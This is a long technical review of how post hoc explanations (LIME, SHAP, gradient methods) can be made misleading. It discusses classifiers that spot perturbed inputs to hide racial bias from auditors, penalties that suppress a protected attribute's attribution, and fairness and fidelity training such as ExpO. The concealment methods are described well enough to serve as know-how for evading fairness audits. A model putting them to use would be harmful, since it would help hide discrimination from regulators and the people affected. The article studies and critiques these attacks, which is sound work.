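Suppose a lender's classifier uses ten features. It refuses real applicants (a score of 1) if they belong to a protected group and approves the rest (a score of 0). It gives any artificial mixture of two applicants a score of 1 if the mixture has a landline telephone and 0 if it doesn't. Half the applicants in the background data are in the group, half have a landline, and the two are unrelated. The average score is 0.5, so the attributions for a refused applicant must sum to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

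If the refused applicant has a landline, the harmless rule happens to give the right answer. Revealing the landline raises the average score from 0.5 to 1, while no other feature changes it. SHAP therefore assigns 0.5 to the landline and 0 to the group, which completely hides the classifier's use of the group.

If she has no landline, the harmless rule gives the wrong answer. Revealing this lowers the average from 0.5 to 0. Once all ten features are known, the input is her real application rather than a mixture, and the score jumps to 1. The feature revealed last gets the credit for this jump, and each feature comes last in a tenth of the orders. The group and each of the eight irrelevant features therefore receive 0.1. The landline receives −0.5 in nine-tenths of the orders and 0.5 in the other tenth, which averages −0.4. The total is −0.4 + 9 × 0.1 = 0.5, as required.

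Local accuracy prevented SHAP from giving the group an attribution of zero, but eight irrelevant features received the same attribution, so the explanation does not single the group out. The explanation does look odd, because its largest attribution favours approval and the lender refused the applicant. Race ranked first for 16% of the COMPAS defendants, which probably also required the classifier to misclassify some mixtures as real people and apply the biased rule to them.

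Race can more easily return to first place in the explanation when the harmless rule uses two features instead of one. If the rule depends on both together, the attribution that one feature would have received is split between them, so race can rank first with a smaller attribution.

LIME only requires its surrogate to fit the perturbed inputs well on average. The real input is one among thousands, so the total error hardly changes even if the surrogate is completely wrong about the actual decision.

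### Why classifiers aimed at LIME did not mislead SHAP

Slack and colleagues built separate classifiers to fool LIME and SHAP, then tested each against the other method. The classifiers aimed at LIME were ineffective against SHAP, while those aimed at SHAP had varying success against LIME.

The likely reason is that the two methods perturb inputs differently. In these experiments, LIME added random noise to every feature, which can create a defendant with 2.37 previous convictions. SHAP replaced feature values with values from the background data, so each value was usually plausible and only the combination might be strange. A classifier that detects LIME's inputs by their noise could easily misclassify SHAP's as real data. It would then apply the biased rule to them, and SHAP would correctly attribute the predictions to race.

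In a further test on COMPAS, Slack and colleagues varied how well the classifiers could tell perturbed inputs from real ones. When the classifiers could not do so reliably, both LIME and SHAP ranked race first. As recognition improved, LIME continued to reveal the use of race for longer than SHAP, but then abruptly stopped doing so. SHAP's explanations began to change sooner and changed more gradually, and hiding race from them completely required very accurate recognition.

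The company therefore needs some idea of which explanation method the auditor will use, but it does not need to know the exact settings. On COMPAS, Slack and colleagues varied how quickly LIME's closeness weights fell off with distance, from a fifth of the default width to about 1.25 times the default, and the concealment worked equally well. It also worked equally well when they summarised SHAP's background data as five or fifteen typical cases, although the classifier had been prepared for ten. Replacing the background data with zeros made the concealment stronger.

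### How far the decisions stayed the same

Slack and colleagues say the altered classifier "behaves exactly like" the original on real data. They checked this with the agreement rate, the share of real test cases on which the two make the same decision. The rate was 100% on all three datasets for the classifiers built to fool LIME. For those built to fool SHAP, it was 91% on COMPAS, 80% on German Credit and 75% on Communities and Crime.

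The claim is therefore true for LIME but not for SHAP. In German Credit, the altered classifier changed the decision for 20 of the 100 test applicants. In Communities and Crime, where SHAP never ranked race first in the easier variant, it changed a quarter of the decisions. SHAP's perturbed inputs resemble real ones, which probably explains both the lower agreement rates and the weaker concealment. The classifier sometimes misidentifies a real case as perturbed and applies the harmless rule to it.

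A rough calculation suggests that the harmless rule decided about 18% of the COMPAS test cases and about half of those in Communities and Crime. An invented feature unrelated to race should match the race rule about half the time by chance, assuming it takes its two values equally often. Each changed decision then implies another case that the harmless rule also decided, but with the same result as the race rule. An explanation that put the invented feature first was largely correct for these cases, so the 100% in the table overstates how often SHAP's explanation was wrong. The classifier that produced this figure was also a good deal less biased than the one it replaced.

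These percentages also come from small test sets. Each applicant in the German Credit test set accounts for one percentage point, so the 80% could easily have been 75% or 85% with a different random split.

Later accounts tend to treat LIME and SHAP alike. The 2026 review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that the experiments comprehensively deceived both methods "with minimal reduction in predictive accuracy". Slack and colleagues measured agreement with the original classifier, not predictive accuracy, and a disagreement of 20% or 25% is not minimal. The review also wrongly lists income prediction among the tasks.

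### Repetitions in 2025 and 2026

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS experiment before testing their own countermeasure. Their results were nearly identical to the originals, including LIME's abrupt failure and SHAP's gradual one. They mostly ran the original code on the original data, so this confirms that the published figures are reproducible but adds little evidence that the result holds elsewhere.

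In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten of the altered classifiers across all three datasets. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions.) They tested how well a single feature could predict a classifier's outputs, basing each prediction on cases with similar values of that feature. The protected attribute alone correctly predicted 99% to 100% of the outputs of the classifiers aimed at LIME, and 95.5% to 99% for those aimed at SHAP.

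These figures compare the altered classifier's outputs with a prediction from the protected attribute, not with the original classifier's decisions, so they are not agreement rates. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the rates that Slack and colleagues reported for SHAP. The protected attribute in German Credit has only two values, so if sex predicts 99% of the outputs, the classifier must be following the sex rule almost everywhere, not in 80% of cases. One possible reason is that such classifiers follow the original rule more closely on the cases used to build them than on new ones. The rebuilt classifiers suggest that concealing the rule does not require low agreement rates. However, Rawal and colleagues scored handwritten explanations, so their results do not show how often SHAP would have failed to reveal the rule in these closer copies.

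*Explainable but Vulnerable* (Mia and Pritom, 2025) is the broadest repetition, covering four cybersecurity datasets (phishing, malware, network intrusion and fraudulent online shops) and four types of model, from logistic regression to neural networks. The starting models were ordinary classifiers that used the protected feature along with many others, which makes them much more realistic than a rule based on race alone. The concealment worked for every dataset and model. For a neural network that detected fraudulent shops, LIME had always ranked the protected feature third, but afterwards the feature dropped out of the top five. SHAP had ranked it first in more than 60% of cases, and ranked it lower afterwards.

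The "protected" features in this study were technical, such as whether a connection had failed logins or a website used HTTPS. The study therefore shows that the method works on other data, but not that anyone has used it to hide discrimination against people. Mia and Pritom also compared accuracy before and after the alteration, not individual decisions. Accuracy stayed close to the original, but two models that are each 90% accurate can still disagree on up to 20% of cases, so it is less clear here than in the original experiment how far behaviour stayed the same.

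Mia and Pritom mostly failed to manipulate explanations with two other published methods, which altered the input rather than the model. One of these, aimed at gradient explanations, had a reported success rate of at least 97.5% on a malware dataset. They had to reimplement it without the original code, and their version succeeded in 8% of attempts on the online shop dataset and in none on the other three. Because they reported these failures, their positive results for Slack and colleagues' approach are more convincing.

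They also tested a manipulation that changes only SHAP's background data. Because the model is untouched, the agreement rate is 100%. They measured the effect on SHAP's attributions averaged over many cases, not on single explanations. The protected feature's importance changed consistently with the versions of SHAP designed for linear models and for neural networks. With the version for decision trees and with Kernel SHAP, it stayed about the same while other features' importance shifted unpredictably. A company could therefore influence a SHAP explanation without changing any decisions, but this method appears less dependable than altering the classifier.

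### LIME explanations of altered neural networks

*Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) showed that someone who can alter a neural network can also control its LIME explanations. LIME usually fits its surrogate to the network's scores rather than its decisions, so an attacker can change the scores, and therefore the explanation, without changing the decision. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, refusal scores of 0.9 and 0.6 both lead to a refusal.

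The experiments produced three kinds of misleading result. In the first, LIME's explanations became uninformative for the whole model. In the second, called fairwashing, the explanations hid the features that decided an unfair model's output. In the third, the model produced a chosen explanation only when the input contained a particular pattern, so an auditor who never used that pattern would see nothing unusual.

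A regulator may worry that a company answers LIME's queries with a fair model while using an unfair one for its customers. Hegde and colleagues also address a safeguard against this, a technical proof that the answers came from the deployed model. In their experiments, such a proof would be genuine but the explanation would still be unfaithful, because the deployed model itself produced the misleading answers. The same applies to Slack and colleagues' classifiers, each of which handled both real and perturbed inputs. Verifying which model answered is still worth doing because it prevents a simple substitution, but it cannot show that the model treats LIME's inputs as it treats real ones.

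When Mia and Pritom tested this approach, it reduced the protected feature's importance on all their datasets, though not always to zero. On the intrusion data, the feature's average importance in LIME fell from 0.35 to 0.14, moving it from first place to third. The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, also fell from 82.13 to 76.89, so some decisions must have changed. On the other datasets, the F1 score stayed close to its original value.

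### What the experiments leave open

Slack and colleagues showed that a classifier can base its decisions on race and still have LIME explanations that give race no weight, so a harmless explanation does not rule out discrimination. They did not estimate how often a company would try this, or how often it would succeed against a competent auditor.

The original experiment limits what we can infer about practice. An invented column unrelated to crime would be a strange reason for calling a defendant high risk, and an auditor who saw it at the top of every explanation would surely ask what it was. German Credit is more realistic in this respect, because a lender could plausibly refuse someone whose loan rate is high relative to her income. Concealment from LIME was also least complete on this dataset, at 91%, but with 100 test applicants and a different dataset, we can't attribute the gap to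 the choice of feature.

The extreme rule also makes concealment from LIME and SHAP look more dangerous than it would be for an auditor with other tools. If every African-American defendant is high risk and nobody else is, counting outcomes by race reveals the bias without any explanation method. A real model would more likely give race a modest weight among many other features, or rely on a proxy feature. Its outcomes would be harder to interpret, but it would also have less bias to hide. Mia and Pritom's results suggest that concealment works for models of this kind too. Another line of work trains a single model to give an attribute no weight, so it does not need separate rules for real and perturbed inputs.

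All these SHAP experiments and all the detailed LIME results come from tabular data, so they provide little evidence about images or text, where LIME perturbs its inputs differently.

As of October 2026, there seems to be no publicly documented case of an organisation using a classifier like these to deceive a customer, auditor or regulator. The company in Slack and colleagues' paper is hypothetical, and the later studies also created their own examples. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that concealment is rare, because a successful deceiver would have harmless explanations to show, and outsiders would usually need the model or records of its decisions to discover the deception.

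## Training a model to give an attribute no weight

Ordinary training rewards a model for correct answers, whichever features it used to reach them. A developer can also penalise the model for depending on a particular feature, which lowers that feature's attribution. This can be done for honest or dishonest purposes.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used such a penalty to correct models that had learned misleading patterns. They cite a model meant to help a hospital decide which pneumonia patients needed care first. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital. That was true in the data, because those patients had received better care, but asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

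Their method trains a neural network to minimise

$$L=\underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}}+\underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2}_{\text{right reasons}}+\underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{small parameters}}$$

Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$ for case $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. In the second, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if an expert has marked feature $d$ as irrelevant to case $n$, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much a small change in the feature would alter the network's log probabilities, so the term grows when the network is sensitive to features marked irrelevant. The last term discourages large parameters $\theta_i$, and $\lambda_1$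 and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the second and last terms.

The method does not reward sensitivity to relevant features, because a good model can be insensitive to a relevant feature when a case is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how sensitive the model should be.

Ross and colleagues reason that if explanations faithfully describe a model, then making the explanations fit expert knowledge should make the model fit it too. This argument depends on the explanations being faithful. The penalty acts on the gradient, so it reduces the model's use of the feature only to the extent that the gradient measures that use.

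In their tests, the penalty reduced the network's reliance on the chosen attribute. One test added a grey square to a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network that scored 96% on ordinary test images scored 55% on these. Penalising sensitivity to the squares returned accuracy to the ordinary level. Another test used small coloured images that two different rules classified equally well. The network learned the same rule in every run until a penalty on the pixels for that rule, applied to about 5% of the images, made it learn the other.

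The digit experiment is convincing because its evidence comes from the network's performance, not from an explanation. The network did well on images where the square was useless, so it could not have been relying on the square. Ross and colleagues mention fairness only as a subject for future work.

### The same kind of penalty on a protected attribute

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, used a penalty of this kind to show that a low attribution is poor evidence of fairness. They fine-tuned trained neural networks with a penalty on sensitivity to one protected attribute, aiming to make the attribute look unimportant while keeping the networks' decisions nearly the same.

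They tested ten combinations of dataset and attribute, using networks of ten different depths, and computed explanations with six methods. Five of these, including the version of SHAP they used, rely on gradients, and the sixth was LIME. For the US census dataset Adult, the table shows the number of people in the training data for whom sex was among the five most important features, averaged over ten runs.

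| Explanation method | Before the penalty | After |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4,029.1 | 28.6 |
| SHAP | 3,821.1 | 0.1 |
| Gradients | 1,984.7 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × input | 4,485.0 | 3.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 4,510.5 | 5.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2,904.2 | 0.0 |

The ranking of sex also fell for people outside the training data. The original networks were much more realistic than Slack and colleagues' rule, which used only race. Sex affected the networks' predictions but was seldom the most important attribute, ranking first for about 106 people under SHAP and about one under LIME.

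The SHAP result is less surprising than it looks, because the penalty acted directly on gradients and Dimanov and colleagues used expected gradients, an approximation that computes SHAP-like attributions from gradients. LIME does not use gradients, so its result is better evidence that the effect carries over to other kinds of explanation. Neither result shows what attributions Kernel SHAP would have produced.

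The decisions changed more than the paper's phrase "little change in accuracy" suggests. This table gives the test results, averaged over the networks of different depths.

| Dataset and attributes | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult: age, race, sex | −2.7 to −3.1 | 10.3% to 10.7% |
| Bank marketing: age, marital status | −2.2 to −2.3 | 7.4% to 7.5% |
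| COMPAS: age, race, sex | −2.7 to −3.2 | 18.4% to 19.0% |
| German Credit: age, sex | −4.2 to −5.8 | 15.9% to 17.7% |

The agreement rate was therefore between 81% and 93%. For sex in Adult, 10.3% of decisions changed and accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Since there are only two possible decisions, about 6.5% of people must have gone from a correct decision to a wrong one, and 3.8% from wrong to correct.

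Dimanov and colleagues also compared six measures of fairness before and after the penalty, including demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets the good outcome, and equal opportunity, which makes the same comparison only among people who deserve that outcome. Some networks became fairer, some less fair, and others hardly changed. In an appendix to a workshop version of the paper, they report that the penalty consistently made shallower networks less fair, while deeper ones gave mixed results. They had no explanation for the difference.

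### Three models with the same explanation

Suppose an auditor finds that sex has an attribution close to zero in every explanation of a lender's model. The model may still use sex, which would make the explanations wrong. Even if it has stopped using sex and the explanations are right, it can go on treating women unfairly, because it relies on a proxy feature or makes more mistakes about women than about men. The auditor would therefore be wrong to read the explanations as evidence of fairness.

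Dimanov and colleagues illustrate this last possibility with five imaginary people. In the version below, the model approves anyone with savings above £5,000 and ignores age. (The savings figures are added for illustration.)

| Applicant | Savings | Deserves approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | £9,000 | yes | approve |
| Mature | £8,000 | yes | approve |
| Mature | £2,000 | no | refuse |
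| Mature | £1,000 | no | refuse |
| Young | £3,000 | yes | refuse |

The model approves both deserving mature applicants and refuses the only young applicant, who is also deserving. Equal opportunity compares approval rates among deserving applicants, which are 100% for the mature group and 0% for the young. The model's decisions are correct for all four mature applicants and wrong for the young one. Its overall approval rates are 50% for mature applicants and 0% for young ones. If 96 more deserving mature people with high savings applied, it would approve 98 of the 100 mature applicants, and the gap in overall approval rates would grow from 50 to 98 points without any change to the model.

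Age has no effect on any of these decisions. With the five applicants as background data, marginal SHAP attributes −0.4 of the young applicant's refusal to savings and 0 to age, which is faithful to the model. Conditional SHAP would attribute −0.2 to each, because being young is enough to predict a refusal in this data.

A group of one is too small to show that a real lender is unfair, since a single mistake moves the rate from 100% to 0%. The example only proves that outcomes can be unequal to any degree even when a model does not depend on the attribute at all.

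Real data can produce the same pattern less dramatically. In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a COMPAS model on three features, none of which was race or strongly correlated with it. SHAP explanations for similar defendants in the two racial groups were statistically indistinguishable, but the share of defendants who received a given label differed by 18 percentage points between the groups. Different rates of reoffending could explain some of that gap, but it was still 16 points when they compared only defendants with the same recorded outcome.

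### Why a flat gradient can hide a difference

Gradients describe only small changes, but many protected attributes in these datasets take just two values.

Consider again the lender whose refusal score is 0.6 × income + 0.4 × group. Replace group, written $g$, with

$$s(g)=3g^2-2g^3$$

This expression is 0 when $g$ is 0 and 1 when $g$ is 1, so every applicant keeps the same score. It rises only between 0 and 1, where there are no applicants, and its slope, $6g-6g^2$, is 0 at both ends. A gradient explanation would therefore give group no weight for any applicant, even though belonging to the group still adds 0.4 to the score.

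A network can have almost no slope with respect to sex at the training cases and still give men and women different outputs. Dimanov and colleagues point to this possibility in the workshop version of their paper, when they explain how their method differs from deleting the attribute.

Marginal SHAP would still give group an attribution of 0.2, because it compares the outputs at 0 and 1 and ignores the slopes there. LIME would also detect the difference if it switched group between its two values. Even expected gradients would detect it, given enough samples, because it averages slopes along the path between a reference case and the applicant, which includes the steep part in the middle.

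The sharp fall in the SHAP rankings therefore suggests that many of Dimanov and colleagues' networks came to depend less on the attribute, rather than only becoming flat at the training cases. It does not prove this, because features interact in a neural network and a ranking shows only how one feature compares with the others.

Dimanov and colleagues argue that the networks were still using the attribute. Their main evidence is that the altered networks were clearly more accurate than networks trained with the attribute held constant for everyone. If the altered networks had not used the attribute, they should have been no more accurate.

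However, this comparison is hard to reconcile with a result from Wang and colleagues. When they deleted sex from Adult, along with other features whose attributions differed between men and women, and retrained their network, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Sex seems to add very little to prediction once the other features are available, so a network without it should not do much worse than one whose accuracy the penalty has already lowered by two or three points. Although the two studies used different networks, the constant-attribute networks may have done badly for some reason other than the loss of sex as a feature.

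Dimanov and colleagues also plotted the average output for each value of the attribute and concluded that the penalty can greatly change how the network responds to it. This does not establish how much of the original dependence remained. Wang and colleagues think the penalty reduces the attribute's influence, and that this makes the decision process fairer even if outcomes remain unequal. The published results do not show which networks had stopped using the attribute and which still used it even though their explanations gave it little weight.

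### Switching the attribute directly

A more direct test is to take each real applicant, change only the protected attribute, and run the model again. For a yes/no attribute and $n$ applicants, the share of decisions that change is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\bigl[\hat y(x_i,0)\neq \hat y(x_i,1)\bigr]$$

where $x_i$ stands for the applicant's other features and $\hat y$ is the decision. The test requires no gradients and no surrogate, and the flat slope in the lending example would not affect it. Switching group changes the score by 0.4 for every applicant.

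Comparing scores as well as decisions can show that a model uses group even when no decision depends on it. A low earner scores 1 in the group and 0.6 outside it, while a high earner scores 0.4 in the group and 0 outside it. If the lender refuses applicants who score 0.7 or more, a low earner is refused only if she is in the group. If the lender lowers the threshold to 0.5, low earners are refused and high earners approved whether or not they are in the group, although the model still uses group to score them. A later change to the threshold could make group affect decisions again.

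The test cannot detect discrimination through proxies. Wang and colleagues point out that the feature "relationship" in the Adult dataset is "husband" or "wife" for about 11,000 people. If an auditor switches a married man's sex but leaves "husband" in place, a model that relies on "relationship" will return the same decision. The auditor could also change "husband" to "wife", but would then have to decide whether to change occupation and working hours too. That choice depends on assumptions about how sex affects a person's life, so the test would no longer be a simple check on the model.

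Switching the attribute can also create inputs that never occur, such as a female husband. A classifier built to treat unreal inputs differently, like those of Slack and colleagues, could give harmless answers to them. An ordinary model may also behave erratically on such inputs. A changed decision therefore proves that the model responds to the attribute in the altered record, but not that the attribute affects many realistic decisions.

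The model in the five-person example would pass this test, because switching age changes nobody's decision. Uneven mistakes show up only when someone compares outcomes between groups. The test also can't be run if the developer has removed the attribute from the inputs.

### Whether the penalty makes outcomes fairer

Wang and colleagues also used Dimanov and colleagues' penalty in good faith. They looked for features whose SHAP attributions differed significantly between similar people in the two groups, then penalised the network's sensitivity to all of them. On Adult, this flagged both sex and "relationship" in every run, so the penalty covered an important proxy for sex as well as sex itself.

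Across eight real datasets and one synthetic one, explanations for the two groups became much more alike. Differences in outcomes narrowed "to some extent", in the paper's words. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points on average with the penalty, compared with 0.8 points after deleting the same features and retraining. The penalty keeps the network closer to its original decision rule, but for a developer who doesn't need that, deletion was simpler and reduced accuracy less.

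Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, used a different penalty from the start of training. They paired each person with the most similar person in the other group and penalised differences between the explanations for the two. Over seven datasets, the average gap in demographic parity fell from 19.1 to 12.2 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.5%.

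Results varied widely between datasets. On LSAT, a dataset of law students, the gap fell from 20.1 points to 6.3. On Adult it fell only from 18.0 to 15.4, and on COMPAS it rose from 23.9 to 26.1. These three datasets are real and unaltered. The researchers had resampled three others to make them less fair and generated the seventh artificially, so the average is a poor guide to how much improvement a developer should expect. SHAP attributions for the protected attribute fell close to zero on all seven datasets, including COMPAS, where outcomes became more unequal.

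A simpler experiment in the same study explains why. Wang and colleagues trained logistic regression models and then set the weight on the protected attribute by hand. With a weight of zero, a gap in outcomes remained, because the data already favoured one group. The gap was smallest when they gave the attribute a small weight in favour of the disadvantaged group, and it grew again with a larger weight.

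The same conflict appeared when they trained networks to equalise outcomes directly. Three established methods narrowed the gap in outcomes, but according to SHAP, the protected attribute then counted in favour of the disadvantaged group. A developer with biased data may therefore have to choose between giving the attribute no weight and giving the groups equal outcomes. Penalties that reward an explanation for accuracy or stability, whatever weight it gives the attribute, do not address this choice.

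One way to pursue both aims is to keep the attribute out of the model's inputs but use it during training to measure unfairness. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) does this with sex and region, using a penalty on the model's predictions to discourage it from reproducing either attribute through proxy features. Because the penalty is on predictions, it does not depend on an explanation being faithful.

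Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, combined a penalty on outcomes with one on attributions. They worked with medical images, where sex and race are not separate inputs, so the attributions describe the network's internal features. For people with the same diagnosis, they compared how much each feature contributed to the score in each group. In their networks, these differences add up exactly to the difference in average scores. If one feature raises a group's average score by 0.3 relative to the other group's and another lowers it by 0.3, the average scores are equal, but the network reaches them differently. A penalty on outcomes alone would miss this disparity, which the penalty on attributions counts as 0.6.

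They trained 960 models to detect malignant skin lesions and glaucoma, measuring fairness by sex in the first task and by race in the second. They tested each of three outcome penalties with and without the attribution penalty. Adding the attribution penalty reduced the gap in error rates between groups by 9% to 39% across all six comparisons, and changed balanced accuracy by at most 0.4 points. In the best case, the gap fell from 6.0 points to 3.7.

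These gains probably overstate the benefit. Özbulak and colleagues tried five strengths of each outcome penalty alone, but 25 combinations of strengths when they added the attribution penalty. They used the test data to pick the model and decision threshold with the smallest gap. The best of 25 models will tend to look better than the best of five even if the extra penalty does nothing. A fairer comparison would try the same number of settings for both approaches and select the models on data separate from the test set.

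## Training a model for higher fidelity and stability scores

A developer acting in good faith may not mind which features appear in an explanation, as long as it describes the model accurately. LIME cannot guarantee an accurate description when the model curves sharply near the input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes the general problem to ordinary training, which optimises prediction and does nothing to make a model suitable for post hoc explanation.

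*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) proposed ExpO (Explanation-based Optimization), which adds a penalty during training that grows when a linear surrogate fits the model badly near the training cases. Unlike Ross and colleagues' penalty, it doesn't need an expert to mark features as irrelevant. ExpO is the strongest case for optimising an explanation metric, mainly because Plumb and colleagues also tested whether people could use the resulting explanations.

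### Two scores for an explanation

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the case to explain, $g$ the surrogate, and $N_x$ a distribution of inputs near $x$. The neighbourhood fidelity of the explanation is

$$F(f,g,N_x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\bigl[(g(x')-f(x'))^2\bigr]$$

This is the average squared gap between the surrogate and the model over nearby inputs. Despite the name, it measures error, so lower is better. Plumb and colleagues also report point fidelity, which measures the gap only at $x$. Point fidelity is a weak test because any line that matches the model at $x$ gets a perfect score, whatever its slope.

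The stability score compares explanations of neighbouring inputs:

$$S(f,e,N_x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\bigl[\lVert e(x,f)-e(x',f)\rVert_2^2\bigr]$$

Here $e(x,f)$ is the explanation of $f$ at $x$, such as the surrogate's coefficients. Lower is better here too.

Neither score depends on whether the model's decisions are correct or fair. The lender's rule of 0.6 × income + 0.4 × group is already linear, so a surrogate allowed to use both features gets perfect scores. ExpO would not penalise this rule, even though it explicitly uses the protected attribute.

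### Penalising what a straight line misses

ExpO trains a model to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(\mathcal{L}(f,x_i,y_i)+\gamma\,\mathcal{R}(f,N^{\text{reg}}_{x_i})\Bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, $\mathcal{R}$ is the penalty for being hard to explain, and $\gamma$ sets how much the second counts. The neighbourhood $N^{\text{reg}}$ used in training can differ from the one used later to measure fidelity.

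To compute $\mathcal{R}$ for a training case, ExpO samples $m$ inputs near it and runs the current model on them. It then fits a linear function to the outputs by least squares, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the mean squared error of that fit. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters to reduce $\mathcal{R}$ and the prediction error together. ExpO uses this simple fit instead of LIME because LIME could be too slow to run at every step and because the penalty must be differentiable.

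Suppose the model computes $f(x)=x^2$ and ExpO samples 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

| $x$ | Model, $x^2$ | Best line, $2x-\tfrac56$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 1 | 7/6 | −1/6 |
| 1.5 | 9/4 | 13/6 | 1/12 |

The mean squared error is (1/144 + 4/144 + 1/144)/3 = 1/72. If training replaced the model with $f(x)=2x-\tfrac56$, the explanation would still be $2x-\tfrac56$, but its error would be 0 because the model had changed to match it.

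If $x^2$ was the right answer, the new model is wrong by 1/6 at $x=1$. The value of $\gamma$ determines how far training should move the outputs toward the line. With $\gamma=1$, and counting only these three points, the sum of the prediction error and the fidelity error is lowest when each output moves halfway to the line, where both errors are 1/288.

ExpO therefore doesn't help an auditor examine a finished model. It produces a different model that is easier to explain, which is useful only if the developer deploys that model.

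Fitting the linear function takes on the order of $d^3+d^2m$ operations for $d$ features, in addition to running the model on $m$ samples. ExpO needs more samples than features, because a linear function with $d$ coefficients can pass exactly through $d$ points and leave no error to penalise. The number of operations therefore grows at least as fast as $d^3$. A faster version, ExpO-1D, picks one feature at random, varies only that feature, and penalises the error of a line fitted along it. The computation this takes depends only on $m$, and on a dataset of songs with 90 features each training step ran about twice as fast. However, if a model multiplies two features together, ExpO-1D would not penalise the interaction, because the output is exactly linear when only one of them varies.

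The penalty differs from ordinary smoothing because it doesn't discourage a steep linear model, whose output changes quickly but is easy to explain. Plumb and colleagues also tried the two standard penalties on large parameters, and neither had much effect on fidelity or stability.

For images, where a change to one pixel means little to a reader, they used a separate penalty for stability. It measures how much the model's output changes near a case, which is only a rough substitute for how much the explanation changes. For example, the model $2x-\tfrac56$ has the same slope everywhere, so its explanation is perfectly stable. But its outputs at 0.5 and 1.5 each differ by 1 from its output at 1, so its penalty is 2/3. The penalty is zero only if the model's output is constant near the case.

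On images of handwritten digits, this penalty reduced the stability score of gradient explanations from 6.94 to 0.0008, while accuracy stayed at 99%. Plumb and colleagues also report that the explanations looked much better and focused more on particular pen strokes. This is evidence that the explanations were more plausible, but the study did not test whether they were more faithful.

### Results on new cases and with a second explainer

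In the main experiments, Plumb and colleagues trained neural networks with and without ExpO on seven regression datasets, with 20 trials on each. They explained each network with both LIME and MAPLE. MAPLE also fits a linear surrogate, but it learns from the data which cases count as near. The table gives average errors on test data, first without ExpO and then with it.

| Dataset | LIME fidelity error | MAPLE fidelity error | Prediction error |
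|---|---|---|---|
| Autompgs | 0.041 → 0.011 | 0.018 → 0.0015 | 0.14 → 0.13 |
| Communities | 0.110 → 0.079 | 0.31 → 0.24 | 0.49 → 0.46 |
| Day | 0.0012 → 0.00004 | 0.0012 → 0.0000003 | 0.001 → 0.000002 |
| Housing | 0.140 → 0.057 | 0.066 → 0.033 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| Music | 0.112 → 0.066 | 0.18 → 0.14 | 0.72 → 0.67 |
| Red wine quality | 0.033 → 0.0025 | 0.013 → 0.0028 | 0.65 → 0.64 |
| Song release year | 0.117 → 0.029 | not tested | 0.583 → 0.557 |

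Many of the explanation errors fell by more than half. Plumb and colleagues put the smallest improvements at around 25%, but MAPLE's neighbourhood error fell by only 22% on the music data, and point fidelity improved by only 18% to 20% in three comparisons. Prediction error stayed about the same or fell slightly. The very large relative gains on the Day dataset matter less than they seem to, because the relationship there is almost linear and every error was already tiny.

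They also trained models to predict which of 9,104 hospital patients would die during their stay. Accuracy was 83.0% without ExpO and 83.4% with it, while LIME's fidelity error fell by about three-quarters and MAPLE's by about half. ExpO-1D reduced LIME's error by more than half, but accuracy fell to 82.0%.

The MAPLE results are important because ExpO did not train on MAPLE's neighbourhoods. If the networks had become linear only on the inputs that ExpO sampled, MAPLE's scores should have improved little. However, the two explainers are not fully independent tests, because both fit linear surrogates and a more linear model is easier for any such method to approximate.

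ExpO also improved explanations of cases it had not trained on. A workshop paper with the same title by Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. If the model's output varies by a limited amount within each neighbourhood, then with high probability the average fidelity error on new cases is not much larger than on the training cases. This result applies only to new cases from the same population, so it would not cover a lender that begins serving a very different group of applicants.

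In the workshop paper, Plumb and colleagues say they left SHAP out of the experiments because its surrogate takes binary inputs that mark each feature as present or absent, which they considered too restrictive. Making a model more linear near an applicant may also do little to improve her SHAP explanation, because SHAP compares her with background cases that can be far from her.

The models also came to rely on different features. In five housing examples, LIME's coefficient for the share of lower-status residents was between −0.18 and −0.28 without ExpO and between −0.43 and −0.47 with it, while the coefficient for distance to employment centres roughly halved. On the wine data, the weight on volatile acidity increased and the weight on sulphates decreased. Similar accuracy therefore does not show that ExpO left the decision process unchanged, and the two sets of housing explanations describe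 models that predict prices in different ways.

### Whether people could use the explanations

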